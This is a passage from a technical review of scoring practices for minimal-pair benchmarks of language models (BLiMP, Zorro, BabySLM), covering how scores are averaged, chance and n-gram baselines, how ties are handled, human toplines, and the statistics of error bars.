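They found that M = 15 and Δ = 5 worked best. With these values, the hidden span lasts about 0.15 seconds and moves 0.05 seconds at a time, so the model predicts most units about three times. This repetition is one reason the product is not a true probability. The scoring method also assumes that the discovered units preserve the difference between a word and its pseudo-word, which they may not.

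### From thousands of pairs to one figure

The result also depends on how researchers average over pairs. Suppose a model scores one word above two of its eight pseudo-words, and another word above both of its two pseudo-words. Across all ten pairs, the accuracy is 40%. Averaging within each word first, as Lavechin and colleagues do for BabySLM, gives (25% + 100%) / 2 = 62.5%. A word with two pseudo-words then counts as much as one with eight, although its result is less reliable.

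Sentence tests involve a similar choice about averaging. Every BLiMP paradigm has 1,000 pairs, so averaging over pairs gives the same result as averaging over paradigms. Averaging over the 12 phenomena can give a different result, because some phenomena have more paradigms than others. For example, a model that scored 50% on each of six agreement paradigms and 80% on each of two ellipsis paradigms would average 57.5% over paradigms and 65% over the two phenomena.

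A single average also hides variation across contrasts and training runs. BabyBERTa averaged 78% on Zorro but scored at chance on several contrasts, including gender agreement and ellipsis. Huebner and colleagues give 80.5% as their main result, from the best of three runs, but the average over ten runs with the same scoring method was 77.9%.

### Separating the message from the grammar

Whichever score one uses, a comparison reveals something about grammar only if both strings carry nearly the same message, as Hu and colleagues argue.

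Their moon example shows why changing a single word isn't enough to ensure this. Combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" gives eight strings, three of which are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" differs by one word from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", so it could be a failed attempt at either.

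In an invented example, the message about one moon has a probability of 10⁻⁵, the message about several moons has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and any particular error has a probability of 10⁻³.

| String | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| "The moon emerges" | 10⁻⁵ |
| "The moon emerge" | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ |
| "The moons emerge" | 10⁻⁹ |

A model with perfect grammar and accurate probabilities would assign the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" ten times the probability of the grammatical "The moons emerge", and the test would mark the model wrong. GPT-2 ranks the two strings the same way. If we instead pair "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges", the grammatical string is a thousand times as probable as the ungrammatical one. In a good pair, the incorrect string should therefore be most plausible as a slip by somebody who meant to say the correct one.

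Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including nearly all of BLiMP. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and two other models for Chinese.

The first prediction was that the log-probabilities of the two members of a pair would be correlated across pairs, because the members share a message. They were, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose members differed more in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this difference with a separate network that represents sentences as vectors. The result is fairly weak support, because the members of a pair share most of their words, so even a model that used only word frequencies would show a strong correlation.

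The second, more informative prediction is that if both sentences in a pair convey the same message, the gap in their log-probabilities should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find them, because both gaps should depend mainly on the error. Hu and colleagues found this correlation in both English and Chinese, using sentences that people had rated one at a time. As they expected, the correlation in English was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. They found no clear sign of this in Chinese, where they had only 213 items.

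The third prediction was that probability would do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences once one mixes them all together, because their messages vary so much. Hu and colleagues measured the separation with a statistic called AUC. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation. They tried the sum, the mean and three scores that correct for how improbable the tokens are to begin with. One of these, SLOR, subtracts each token's overall log-probability, based on its frequency, before averaging:

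SLOR(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

The mean and SLOR did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75. On ordinary comparisons within pairs, the same models were about 80% accurate.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, so Hu and colleagues chose models trained on large amounts of text. They did not test the account on child-scale models, for which the assumption is much less safe. Child-scale data may also shrink the gap within a pair. The account predicts a large gap because errors are rare, but CHILDES includes a good deal of the children's own talk. Some errors, such as missing verb endings, are probably fairly common in training data that includes this talk.

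On this account, some earlier results may underestimate models because they come from loosely matched pairs, and Hu and colleagues name the study by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues as an example. In a related collection of sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, they found a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck paired with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A model's choice between those two would reveal little about its knowledge of grammar.

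### The objection that people need no comparison

Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and that if probability tracked grammar, it would offer a cut-off between good and bad sentences. According to Hu and colleagues, Leivada and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare people's judgments of single sentences with a model's choices between two.

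Hu and colleagues reply that no such cut-off can exist for raw probability. Language models give some probability to every string, including ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be of any length, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as they get longer, so for any ungrammatical string there are infinitely many grammatical sentences with a lower probability. The lack of a cut-off is therefore not evidence that a model lacks grammar.

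That argument does not cover scores corrected for length. The reply for those scores rests on the results above, and someone could still find a correction that better separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best models also almost always produce grammatical sentences, yet the probabilities they give to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is a puzzle.

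Hu and colleagues argue that a fair test should suit whatever it is testing. This is a good reason to use sentence pairs when testing whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule, but a weaker one when testing whether it matches human speakers, who can also judge single sentences.

### Asking in words

Prompting a model to choose the better string tends to underestimate what it has learned. Researchers sometimes have to do this anyway because some commercial models' probabilities aren't available. For models such as GPT-5, *CxMP* uses prompts that ask for a choice between sentences labelled A and B, and assigns the labels at random in case the model is biased towards one label.

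*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable such answers can be. The researchers asked five models from 2024 and 2025 which of two pseudo-words seemed closer in meaning to a real word, a task that 60 Italian speakers had done. There is no correct answer, so they measured how often a model agreed with each person. Agreement ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one model, with one version of the prompt, was reliably above 50%. A much simpler program called fastText, which represents a word by the letter sequences in it, agreed with people 66.3% of the time.

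Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization or gaps in the training data could explain the difference. The way they questioned the models may also have contributed. They asked each model every question three times, and it gave the same answer all three times on only 16% to 60% of the items, depending on the model, prompt and experiment. Coin flips would match on 25%. Such unstable answers pull agreement towards 50%, whatever the model has learned about word forms. The comparison also favours fastText, because the researchers calculated its choices directly from its representations instead of prompting it.

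### Words with and without a sentence

Reading probabilities directly doesn't remove every problem of this kind. For *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, the researchers Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß gave models the spot-the-word task with 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare English words, each paired with a pseudo-word made using Wuggy, such as "monding" for "sending". They presented each item in three ways: after a single space, in a film subtitle that had contained the real word, and at a random place in an unrelated sentence.

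They trained small Llama networks on 10 million words from the BabyLM corpus. Some read single characters, and others read subwords, which are frequent chunks of text that may be whole words or parts of words. They also tested the Pythia models, trained on 825 gigabytes of text, and two GPT-2 networks trained on 100 million words. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Tokens | Alone, frequent words | Alone, rare words | Original sentence, frequent words | Unrelated sentence, frequent words |
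|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | subwords | 35.6% | 79.1% | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| GPT-2 | characters | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Largest Llama | subwords | 83.6% | 68.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Largest Llama | characters | 99.0% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Largest Pythia | subwords | 87.8% | 81.6% | 97.9% | 76.5% |

The subword GPT-2's 35.6% can't be the result of guessing, because it scored the pseudo-word higher than the real word in almost two thirds of the pairs. In the original sentences, it scored the real word higher 99.0% of the time.

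Tokenization probably explains part of this. A character model reads a word and its pseudo-word as the same number of tokens, but a subword model tends to split the pseudo-word into more tokens than the real word, as Bunzeck and Zarrieß show in an appendix. They also average the score over tokens, which can help the pseudo-word as it helped "giggles" earlier. If "sending" is one token, the model has to predict it without any context. If "monding" is split into "mond" and "ing", the easily predicted "ing" raises the average.

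This effect should be strongest for frequent words, which are the most likely to be single tokens. The subword GPT-2 did do much worse on frequent words than on rare ones, but the subword Llama and Pythia models, scored the same way, did better on frequent words, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Summed scores would help show how much averaging affects the results, but Bunzeck and Zarrieß report only averages.

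The lack of context also matters, because these models learn to predict words from the text before them, and a single space provides almost no context. Many subword tokenizers also attach a space to the word that follows it, so a space on its own may have been rare in training. The model's probabilities after a lone space may therefore reflect the unusual input more than its knowledge of words.

The original sentences may have the opposite problem and make the task too easy. The real word came from the sentence, so a model can give it the higher probability because it fits the context, without having learned that "monding" is not a word. Bunzeck and Zarrieß added the unrelated sentences to remove this help. In those sentences, the subword models scored between 71% and 85% on frequent words, and the character models scored 98% or more. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that subword models may sometimes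 give a pseudo-word the higher probability because their strong predictions about what comes next give a low probability to a real word that doesn't fit.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that subword models struggle to learn words as such and depend on syntax to recognise them. Consistent with that, character models learned words before grammar, while subword models improved on both at the same time. Early in training, the subword Llamas scored pseudo-words above real words, and this reversed only after the first tenth of training. Even so, the 35.6% is poor evidence that the subword GPT-2 had failed to learn frequent words, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite earlier work in which subword GPT-2 models scored 70% on BabySLM's word pairs.

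The subword models did better on grammar. The two GPT-2 models were nearly equal on BLiMP, at 77.8% with subwords and 77.4% with characters, but every subword Llama beat the character Llama of the same design. The middle-sized character Llama picked the real word in 98.9% of the frequent pairs without context, but scored 51.1% on BLiMP.

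## Setting chance and the other baselines

Random guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so a score of 51.1% looks like guessing. A system with no knowledge of grammar can also score well above or below 50%, depending on its fixed preferences and how the evaluation software treats ties. A model that only counts short sequences of words may score 63%, so a score that high can also be misleading. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with those of simpler systems on the same sentence pairs, as well as with 50%.

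### Why a blind guesser scores 50%

Suppose a scorer flips a coin for each pair. It has a probability of ½ of being right on any one pair, so over N pairs

expected accuracy = (N × ½) / N = ½

This holds no matter how difficult the pairs are or how much they resemble each other. A single run will usually score slightly above or below 50%, and the gap shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

A model that has learned nothing relevant may still consistently prefer one word to another, and it will then score 50% only if the preferred word is correct half the time. In one Zorro paradigm, the model has to choose "himself" or "herself" to match a name. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that always choosing "himself" scores 52.75%, because "himself" is correct slightly more often. Always choosing "herself" would score 47.25%. BabyBERTa scored 51.75%, which a preference for "himself" could explain.

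The imbalance can be much larger on tests that aren't made of pairs. The BabyLM Challenge also includes fine-tuning tasks, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the score for always giving the most common answer on each. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, that score is 64.0%. One model trained on 10 million words got 64.8%, which is far above 50% but only 0.8 points above that baseline.

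### Random baselines in practice

Lavechin and colleagues report a measured random baseline for BabySLM. It scores 49.2% on the lexical task and 49.3% on the syntactic task on the test set, and 52.5% and 50.0% on the smaller development set. The paper lists this baseline with zero hours of training data but doesn't explain how the baseline selects one member of each pair.

The lexical development set contains about 18,000 pairs, and coin flips over that many would almost never miss 50% by 2.5 points, so the score probably did not come from random guessing. An untrained network could easily miss by that much, because its arbitrary preferences for certain sounds would affect many pairs in the same way. Whatever the cause, a lexical score of 52% on the development set would not be evidence of word knowledge.

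Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, built a random scorer whose workings they describe in full. For each sentence, it draws a target log-probability R at random between −100 and 0. It then gives every token in the sentence the same probability, chosen so that the total comes to R:

L × [α − ln(e^α + V − 1)] = R

L is the number of tokens in the sentence and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The scorer gives the actual next token a raw score of α and every other token 0, and the expression in square brackets is the resulting log-probability of the actual token. A short search finds the α that satisfies the equation. Since R doesn't depend on the sentence, the grammatical member of a pair should score higher half the time.

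The scorer got 54.3% on BLiMP and 43.0% on the BLiMP supplement, a companion set about dialogue and questions. Păpușoi and Nisioi call these results a "true no-signal floor" and do not explain why they differ from 50%. BLiMP has so many pairs that independent random draws should score within about a point of 50%. The evaluation software counted ties as correct, but this could only have raised the scores, so it can't explain the 43.0%. Perhaps the draws weren't independent, or some other part of the software affected the results.

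Treating 54.3% as the chance level for BLiMP would be a mistake until somebody finds the cause, because a model that scored 53% would appear to be below chance even though a guesser's expected score is still 50%. The result is more useful as a warning that random scorers need checking too.

### When a tie counts as correct

Păpușoi and Nisioi discovered the tie rule because one of their simplest systems did suspiciously well. It scores a sentence by adding up how common its words are in the training text, ignoring their order. In the better of two versions, each word w contributes

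zipf(w) = 3 + log₁₀(10⁶ × c(w) / N)

where c(w) is the number of times the word occurs and N is the number of words in the text. A word that occurs once per million words contributes 3, a word that occurs once per thousand contributes 6, and an unseen word contributes 0. With counts from the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus, this system scored 66.3% on BLiMP. That was better than any of the researchers' n-gram models, and slightly better than their best LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence one token at a time.

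The explanation is that in 22 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, both sentences contain exactly the same words in a different order. One pair contrasts "Roger has noticed whose rivers?" with "Whose has Roger noticed rivers?". A system that ignores word order must give both sentences the same score, and the BabyLM evaluator counted every such tie as a correct answer. The word-frequency system therefore got 100% on all 22 paradigms. On the other 45 it averaged 49.8%. Together these give the reported score:

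(22 × 1 + 45 × 0.498) / 67 = 0.663

If a tie earned half a point, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, the result would be

(22 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.498) / 67 = 0.499

The system had therefore learned nothing that helped it on BLiMP overall. Results on individual paradigms are just as misleading. The strongest model in the study was GPT-BERT, the winning design of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. On one paradigm, with sentences like "There weren't all students noticing some box", GPT-BERT scored 23.6%, while a word-frequency baseline scored 100%.

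These scores came from the 2024 evaluator. To test the 2025 version, Păpușoi and Nisioi built a dummy model that gives both sentences in every pair the same score, and it got 100%. The model produced invalid numbers for some tokens, which made both sentences' totals invalid. The evaluator treated these totals as a tie, and it counts ties as correct. A variant that produced only valid numbers got 99.69%, because small technical differences between some sentences broke a few of the ties.

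*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the opposite rule. It defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. The table shows what the two systems without grammar would score on BLiMP under each rule.

| Rule for ties | Same score for every sentence | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 66.3% |
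| Half a point | 50% | 49.9% |
| Error | 0% | 33.4% |

Counting ties as errors probably lowered the scores of one of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' baselines, a model trained on sequences of word classes, such as noun, verb and adverb, instead of words. "Himself" and "herself" belong to the same class, so the model should usually assign the same probability to both sentences in each pair of the pronoun paradigm. It scored 1.95% there, and 0% on a BLiMP paradigm about "ever" and negation. Guessing would give 50%, so nearly all these pairs were most likely ties. The model's 37.9% average on BLiMP therefore makes it look worse than guessing, even though it assigned equal probabilities to both sentences in many pairs.

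The 2026 BabyLM evaluator may still count ties as correct. Both the 2026 call for papers (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*) and the BabyLM guidelines say that the evaluator builds on the 2025 version, and neither mentions a change in how it handles ties.

The rule probably makes little difference for most entries, because a neural network rarely gives two different sentences exactly the same probability. It matters more for systems that ignore word order and for models with a bug that makes their scores invalid. It can also affect n-gram models, which usually replace every word absent from their training data with the same "unknown" token, so two sentences that differ only in unknown words get the same probability.

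A simple safeguard is to report the number of ties. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of pairs about words like "ever" that usually need a negative, reports ties alongside accuracy. In Czech, 2.6% of the pairs were ties and accuracy was 52.8%, so the rule for scoring ties could move accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points, nearly as much as its 2.8-point distance from 50%. English had no ties, so the rule made no difference there.

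### What an untrained network rules out

An untrained network has the same design as the model under test, but its parameters still have their random starting values. Any score it gets must come from the network's design, the tokenizer, the scoring method or the test.

The tokenizer can strongly affect an untrained network's scores. Before training, a network gives every token roughly the same probability, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the log-probability of a string with N tokens is about −N × ln V. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, each extra token lowers the score by about 9. That is usually far more than the random differences between tokens, so the network nearly always scores the string with fewer tokens higher.

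On a spot-the-word task, this preference could produce a high score, because subword tokenizers tend to split pseudo-words into more pieces than real words. An untrained network would then often choose the real word. Its information about which forms are common would come entirely from the tokenizer, which was built by counting character sequences in a body of text. If the trained model scored 80%, interpreting that result would require knowing whether the untrained one had scored 50% or 75%.

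This advantage disappears if the tokens are single characters or phonemes, or if you average the token scores instead of adding them up. The untrained network therefore has to use the same tokenizer and scoring method as the trained one, or its score isn't a fair baseline.

### What word frequency rules out

A trained model might do better than an untrained one only because it has learned which words are common. The 49.8% from Păpușoi and Nisioi, with ties removed, suggests that this knowledge doesn't help on BLiMP as a whole, but it can help on particular paradigms. On pairs such as "The worn jacket was smooth" and "The wore jacket was smooth", word frequency alone gave 61.2%, so a score of 60% on that paradigm would not be evidence that a model knows participles. Word frequency alone cannot explain the LSTM's 87.4% or GPT-BERT's 99.6%.

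Some scoring methods already remove the effect of frequency. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of minimal pairs in Romanian, uses SLOR, which subtracts each token's overall log-probability. A system that used only token frequencies would get a SLOR of zero for every sentence, so every pair would be a tie. The simplest baseline that can tell the sentences apart must therefore use at least some context.

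### What n-gram models rule out

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts of short word sequences. It has no representation of subjects, clauses or any other grammatical structure. If an n-gram model does as well as a neural network on some paradigm, the network's score there is not evidence that the network has learned more than which words tend to occur near each other.

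In the original BLiMP study, Warstadt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 3.1 billion tokens of news text. It scored 61.2%, compared with 69.8% for an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. They concluded that nearby words alone are probably not enough to solve BLiMP. On determiner-noun agreement, the 5-gram model's score dropped by an average of 35 points when an adjective separated the two words, as in "that nice man", while the neural networks' scores dropped by only 3 to 5 points. A 5-gram model can represent a sequence of three words, but its training data is much less likely to contain the right three words together than the right two.

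The 5-gram model, which only counts word sequences, had scores ranging from 36.9% on ellipsis to 79.5% on irregular verb forms. A network that scored 75% on both phenomena would therefore do much better than the 5-gram model on ellipsis but worse on irregular forms.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on AO-CHILDES, the same 5 million words of CHILDES that BabyBERTa was trained on, and tested both models on the same minimal pairs. On Zorro, the 5-gram model averaged 63.4% and BabyBERTa 78.9%. On BLiMP, they averaged 50.7% and 60.7%.

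These averages hide large differences in both directions:

| Zorro paradigm | 5-gram model | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner next to its noun | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| Adjective between determiner and noun | 50.5% | 89.9% |
| Phrase between subject and verb | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Questions about an object | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Subject form of pronouns | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| Ellipsis | 66.6% | 55.3% |

BabyBERTa's advantage was small when the determiner and noun were next to each other and almost 40 points when an adjective separated them. That is good evidence that it had learned something about agreement beyond common word pairs. Its 94.7% on pronouns is weaker evidence of grammar than its 72.9% on agreement across a phrase, because the 5-gram model did even better on pronouns.

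Either the 5-gram model or its word-class version beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms. For BLiMP, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues report 21 of 67 in their text and 23 in their table. They conclude that simple baselines can readily match neural models trained on child-scale data. This is true of many individual paradigms, but not of the averages, where BabyBERTa led by 10 points on BLiMP and more than 15 on Zorro.

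They also report an "oracle", which counts a pair as correct if either of the two 5-gram models gets it right. It averaged 83.4% on Zorro, above BabyBERTa. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison. Two independent coin flippers scored the same way would get 75% instead of the usual 50%, since both would be wrong on only a quarter of the pairs. The oracle got 68.3% on BLiMP, which is below that 75%.

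One of the paper's arguments that Zorro is too easy appears to rest on a mistake. The text gives the 5-gram model's Zorro score as 78.9%, but the table lists that as BabyBERTa's score. The 5-gram model's correct score, 63.4%, is still much higher than its 50.7% on BLiMP, but BLiMP also contains many words missing from CHILDES.

An n-gram model's score also depends on its training text. Păpușoi and Nisioi's 5-gram model scored 63.4% on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM corpus, but only 59.8% when trained on 100 million. They suggest that the smaller corpus happens to be closer to the patterns in the test. Comparing these figures directly with Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' 50.7% would be risky, because the two studies treat ties in opposite ways.

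In Păpușoi and Nisioi's study, the LSTM trained on 10 million words scored between 60.7% and 66.1% on BLiMP, depending on the tokenizer. Every score was more than 10 points above chance, but some were below the 5-gram model's 63.4% and none was more than 3 points above it. GPT-BERT, trained on the same text, scored 78.7% to 79.6%, clearly better than both.

The Romanian results show why the n-gram model should learn from the same text as the network. Popa and colleagues trained a trigram model, GPT-2 and GPT-BERT from scratch on each of two sources. The first was captions from children's videos. The second was the child-directed speech, children's books and film subtitles that make up the Romanian part of BabyBabelLM, a multilingual collection.

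| Training text | Trigram | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 1 million words | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| BabyBabelLM, 1 million words | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Captions, 10 million words | 61% | 73% | 77% |

GPT-2 scored 65% when trained on a million words from either source. This was 10 points better than the trigram model with captions, but only 3 points better with BabyBabelLM, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The BabyBabelLM result is therefore much weaker evidence that GPT-2 had learned anything beyond three-word sequences.

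N-gram models can also help explain scores below chance. When Lavechin and colleagues trained an LSTM on increasing amounts of transcribed speech, its syntactic accuracy on BabySLM first fell to 45%, at about 75,000 words, and later rose well above 50%. They traced the fall to pairs that test the order of nouns and verbs, such as "The dragon says" and "The says dragon". A 3-gram model showed the same pattern of a slight fall and then a rise. The LSTM had probably learned misleading patterns in which words occur together before it had seen enough text to learn the correct order.

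### Human scores

The upper end of the scale is often human performance rather than 100%. BLiMP has two human figures, 88.6% for individuals and 96.4% for the majority vote. The BabyLM Challenge uses the individual figure, but Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority figure might be a more accurate reference.

If each of the 20 people who judged a pair had an independent 88.6% chance of agreeing with its label, the majority would agree almost every time. In fact, the majority disagreed, or the judges split evenly, on about 12 of the 335 pairs tested, which suggests that those labels are doubtful. The 88.6% figure also includes people's slips, and Warstadt and colleagues paid their judges 25 cents for every five judgments. A model that shared the grammar of English speakers and made no slips should therefore score about 96%, while a typical person doing the task quickly should score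 about 88.6%.

The choice of human baseline affects how close child-scale models appear to human performance. GPT-BERT has the best BLiMP scores in Bazin and colleagues' review, at 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. The 86% score is less than 3 points below the individual human figure but more than 10 points below the majority figure.

Human scores also differ between phenomena. Individual agreement is lowest on control and raising, at 83.9%, and highest on reflexives such as "themselves", at 97.5%. Control and raising concern the unstated subjects of verbs like "escape" in "bound to escape". On ellipsis, people scored 85.0% and the large GPT-2 model scored 86.6%. A model that scored 85% on both ellipsis and reflexives would match people on the first but be well below them on the second.

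All these judges were adults. Bazin and colleagues defend the comparison by citing evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that English-speaking children learn some constructions late, including passives, which BLiMP tests. For a model trained on 5 million words, even the individual adult figure may therefore be too high on some paradigms, and a child's score on the same pairs would be a better reference.

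The Romanian set has a more precise human reference than BLiMP. At least 50 native speakers judged every pair in the initial set of 508 items, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Any two of them chose the same sentence 93.1% of the time.

### Toplines

Another upper reference is a topline, the score of a system with some advantage over the model under test, such as more data or easier input. On Popa and colleagues' initial set, two Romanian models trained on large amounts of text scored 90% and 92%, while two much larger multilingual models scored only 82%. With only the multilingual models as toplines, GPT-BERT's 77% would have looked nearly as good as a model can get.

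For models that learn from speech, the most useful topline is a text model trained on the same material. BabySLM offers several:

| System | Training text | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | none | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| LSTM on phonemes | Providence, 1.2 million words | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| LSTM on written words | Providence, 1.2 million words | | 65.1% |
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES, 5 million words | | 70.4% |

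The two LSTMs learned from transcripts of the same 128 hours of Providence recordings that Lavechin and colleagues used to train a speech model. The LSTMs' scores show how much a network of this kind can learn from that much conversation when it doesn't have to identify speech sounds from audio. For a speech model trained on Providence, 75.4% is therefore a more realistic upper reference on the lexical task than 100%. BabyBERTa's 70.4% is a looser reference for syntax, because it was trained on about four times as much text and has a different design.

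Even between text models, the form of the input makes a large difference. The LSTM scored 10 points higher on syntax with written words than with phonemes from the same conversations. The phoneme model's 55.1% is the closer comparison for speech, because a speech model also has to find where words begin and end. This topline is less than 6 points above the random baseline, so a speech model that learned half as much about syntax as the phoneme model would score only about 52%.

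## Deciding whether a score differs from chance

A speech model that scores 52% on BabySLM's sentence pairs may have learned a little syntax, or it may have learned none and scored above 50% by chance. The number of pairs needed to distinguish these possibilities depends on whether the pairs are independent and on other sources of variation, such as the voices or the training run.

### How far luck can move a score

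If a model has accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 pairs and p = 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.1 points, so 95% of guessers would score between 46.9% and 53.1%.

A model whose true accuracy is 52% would score outside that range only about a quarter of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For 52% against 50%, that takes

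n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900 pairs

Distinguishing a true accuracy of 51% from chance takes about 19,600 pairs. When Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, they assumed that 1,000 pairs per paradigm would be enough to limit random noise. That number is enough to detect a true accuracy of 55% about nine times in ten, but not to detect 52% that reliably.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a program for calculating such statistics, reports that the dominant practice is still to give a single accuracy figure with no error bar.

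A score of 50% is often the wrong baseline. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, found that in 70.3% of BabySLM's lexical test pairs, the real word has more typical three-phoneme sequences than the pseudo-word. A scorer that used only this information would get about 70%. The phoneme LSTM's score of 75.4% is therefore far above 50% but only about 5 points above what three-phoneme sequences alone could give.

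When the reference is another system's score on the same pairs, Miller advises working with the difference on each pair. The standard error of the overall difference is then

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results. Suppose a trained network scores 56% on 1,000 pairs and an untrained one 52%. If we ignore the correlation, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 4-point difference is not significant. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the difference is significant.

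### Pairs that share words

These formulas assume that success on one pair says nothing about success on another. But if a model handles "dragon" badly, it will probably fail on many of the pairs that contain "dragon". With m pairs per noun and a correlation of ρ between the results on pairs that share a noun,

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 pairs per noun and a correlation of 0.2 among them, 1,000 pairs give only as much information as about 208 independent pairs (1,000 / 4.8). The 95% interval widens from ±3.1 to ±6.8 points, so a score of 56% is no longer distinguishable from chance.

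A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Padovani and colleagues cite earlier agreement results in which models scored 100% with the frequent verb "is" and only about 60% with the rarer "swims". If half the pairs in a test used a verb of each kind, the correlation would be 0.25. BLiMP also repeats words often. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) counts 2,607 different nouns, verbs and adjectives in it, and the 20 most frequent account for 14.3% of all occurrences.

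Miller calculated the effect of this kind of overlap on real tests of large models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

The plain interval is still correct for a model that guesses by coin flip, because its choices are independent even when pairs share words. A network with arbitrary preferences for particular nouns would also average 50% over many possible tests, but its scores would vary much more from test to test. A score of 55% on the 1,000 pairs above therefore rules out coin flipping but not such preferences.

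Overlap can also make a score more precise. Suppose a test pairs "giggle" with "giggles" twice, once after "The girl" and once after "The girls". A model that always prefers "giggles" gets exactly one of the two pairs right, so the preference cancels out and the plain interval is too wide.

Pairs in one paradigm share a template as well as words, so White and Arase treat each paradigm's average as a single observation when they calculate intervals. If paradigm scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the interval for BLiMP's 67 paradigms would be ±4.8 points, compared with ±0.4 if all 67,000 pairs were treated as independent. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about English grammar in general, because BLiMP's paradigms are only a sample of it. It is too wide for a claim about these 67 contrasts alone, but ±0.4 would still be too narrow because the pairs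 share words.

### Voices, seeds and training samples

The items are only one source of variation. A speech test also uses particular synthetic voices, and the model comes from one training run, with one seed and one sample of language. If these sources act independently, their variances add up. The standard deviations for voices and seeds in this example are invented:

| Source | Standard deviation | Number sampled | Variance of the average |
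|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 points | 18,000 | 0.1 |
| Voices | 6 points | 2 | 18.0 |
| Seeds | 2 points | 1 | 4.0 |

The total variance is 22.1, so the standard error is 4.7 points. Using ten times as many pairs would hardly change the standard error, but using eight voices instead of two would reduce it to 2.9.

In *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026), the choice of interval changes the conclusion. The paper compares two versions of a tokenization method on BLiMP. One version lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in a small model and by 2.9 in a larger one, a difference of 1.1 points between the two sizes. Resampling the 67,000 pairs gives an interval of 0.8 to 1.4 for that difference, which excludes zero. But each model had only three seeds, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across them. An interval based on that variation runs from about −0.1 to 2.3, which includes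 zero. The paper states that the interval from resampling pairs is not a substitute for uncertainty about training seeds.

Child-scale models can vary more than this. Feng and colleagues report a spread of roughly 1 to 3 points across seeds on Zorro for most of their models. Scores also depend on the training text. Păpușoi and Nisioi's n-gram models, which have no seed, all did better on BLiMP when trained on the smaller of the two BabyLM corpora.

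The error bars on BabySLM's learning curves show variation between separate training sets. This is useful for small amounts of data, but all 128 hours of Providence make only one training set, so the final point on the Providence curve can't have this kind of error bar. The bars also don't cover variation between voices.

### BabySLM's ten-point gap

Lavechin and colleagues print development scores beside the test scores, and on the lexical task some of them differ widely:

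| System | Test | Development | Test minus development |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA, trained on Providence | 56.8% | 47.1% | 9.7 |
| STELA, trained on SEEDLingS | 49.5% | 45.4% | 4.1 |
| Random baseline | 49.2% | 52.5% | −3.3 |
| LSTM on phonemes | 75.4% | 75.2% | 0.2 |

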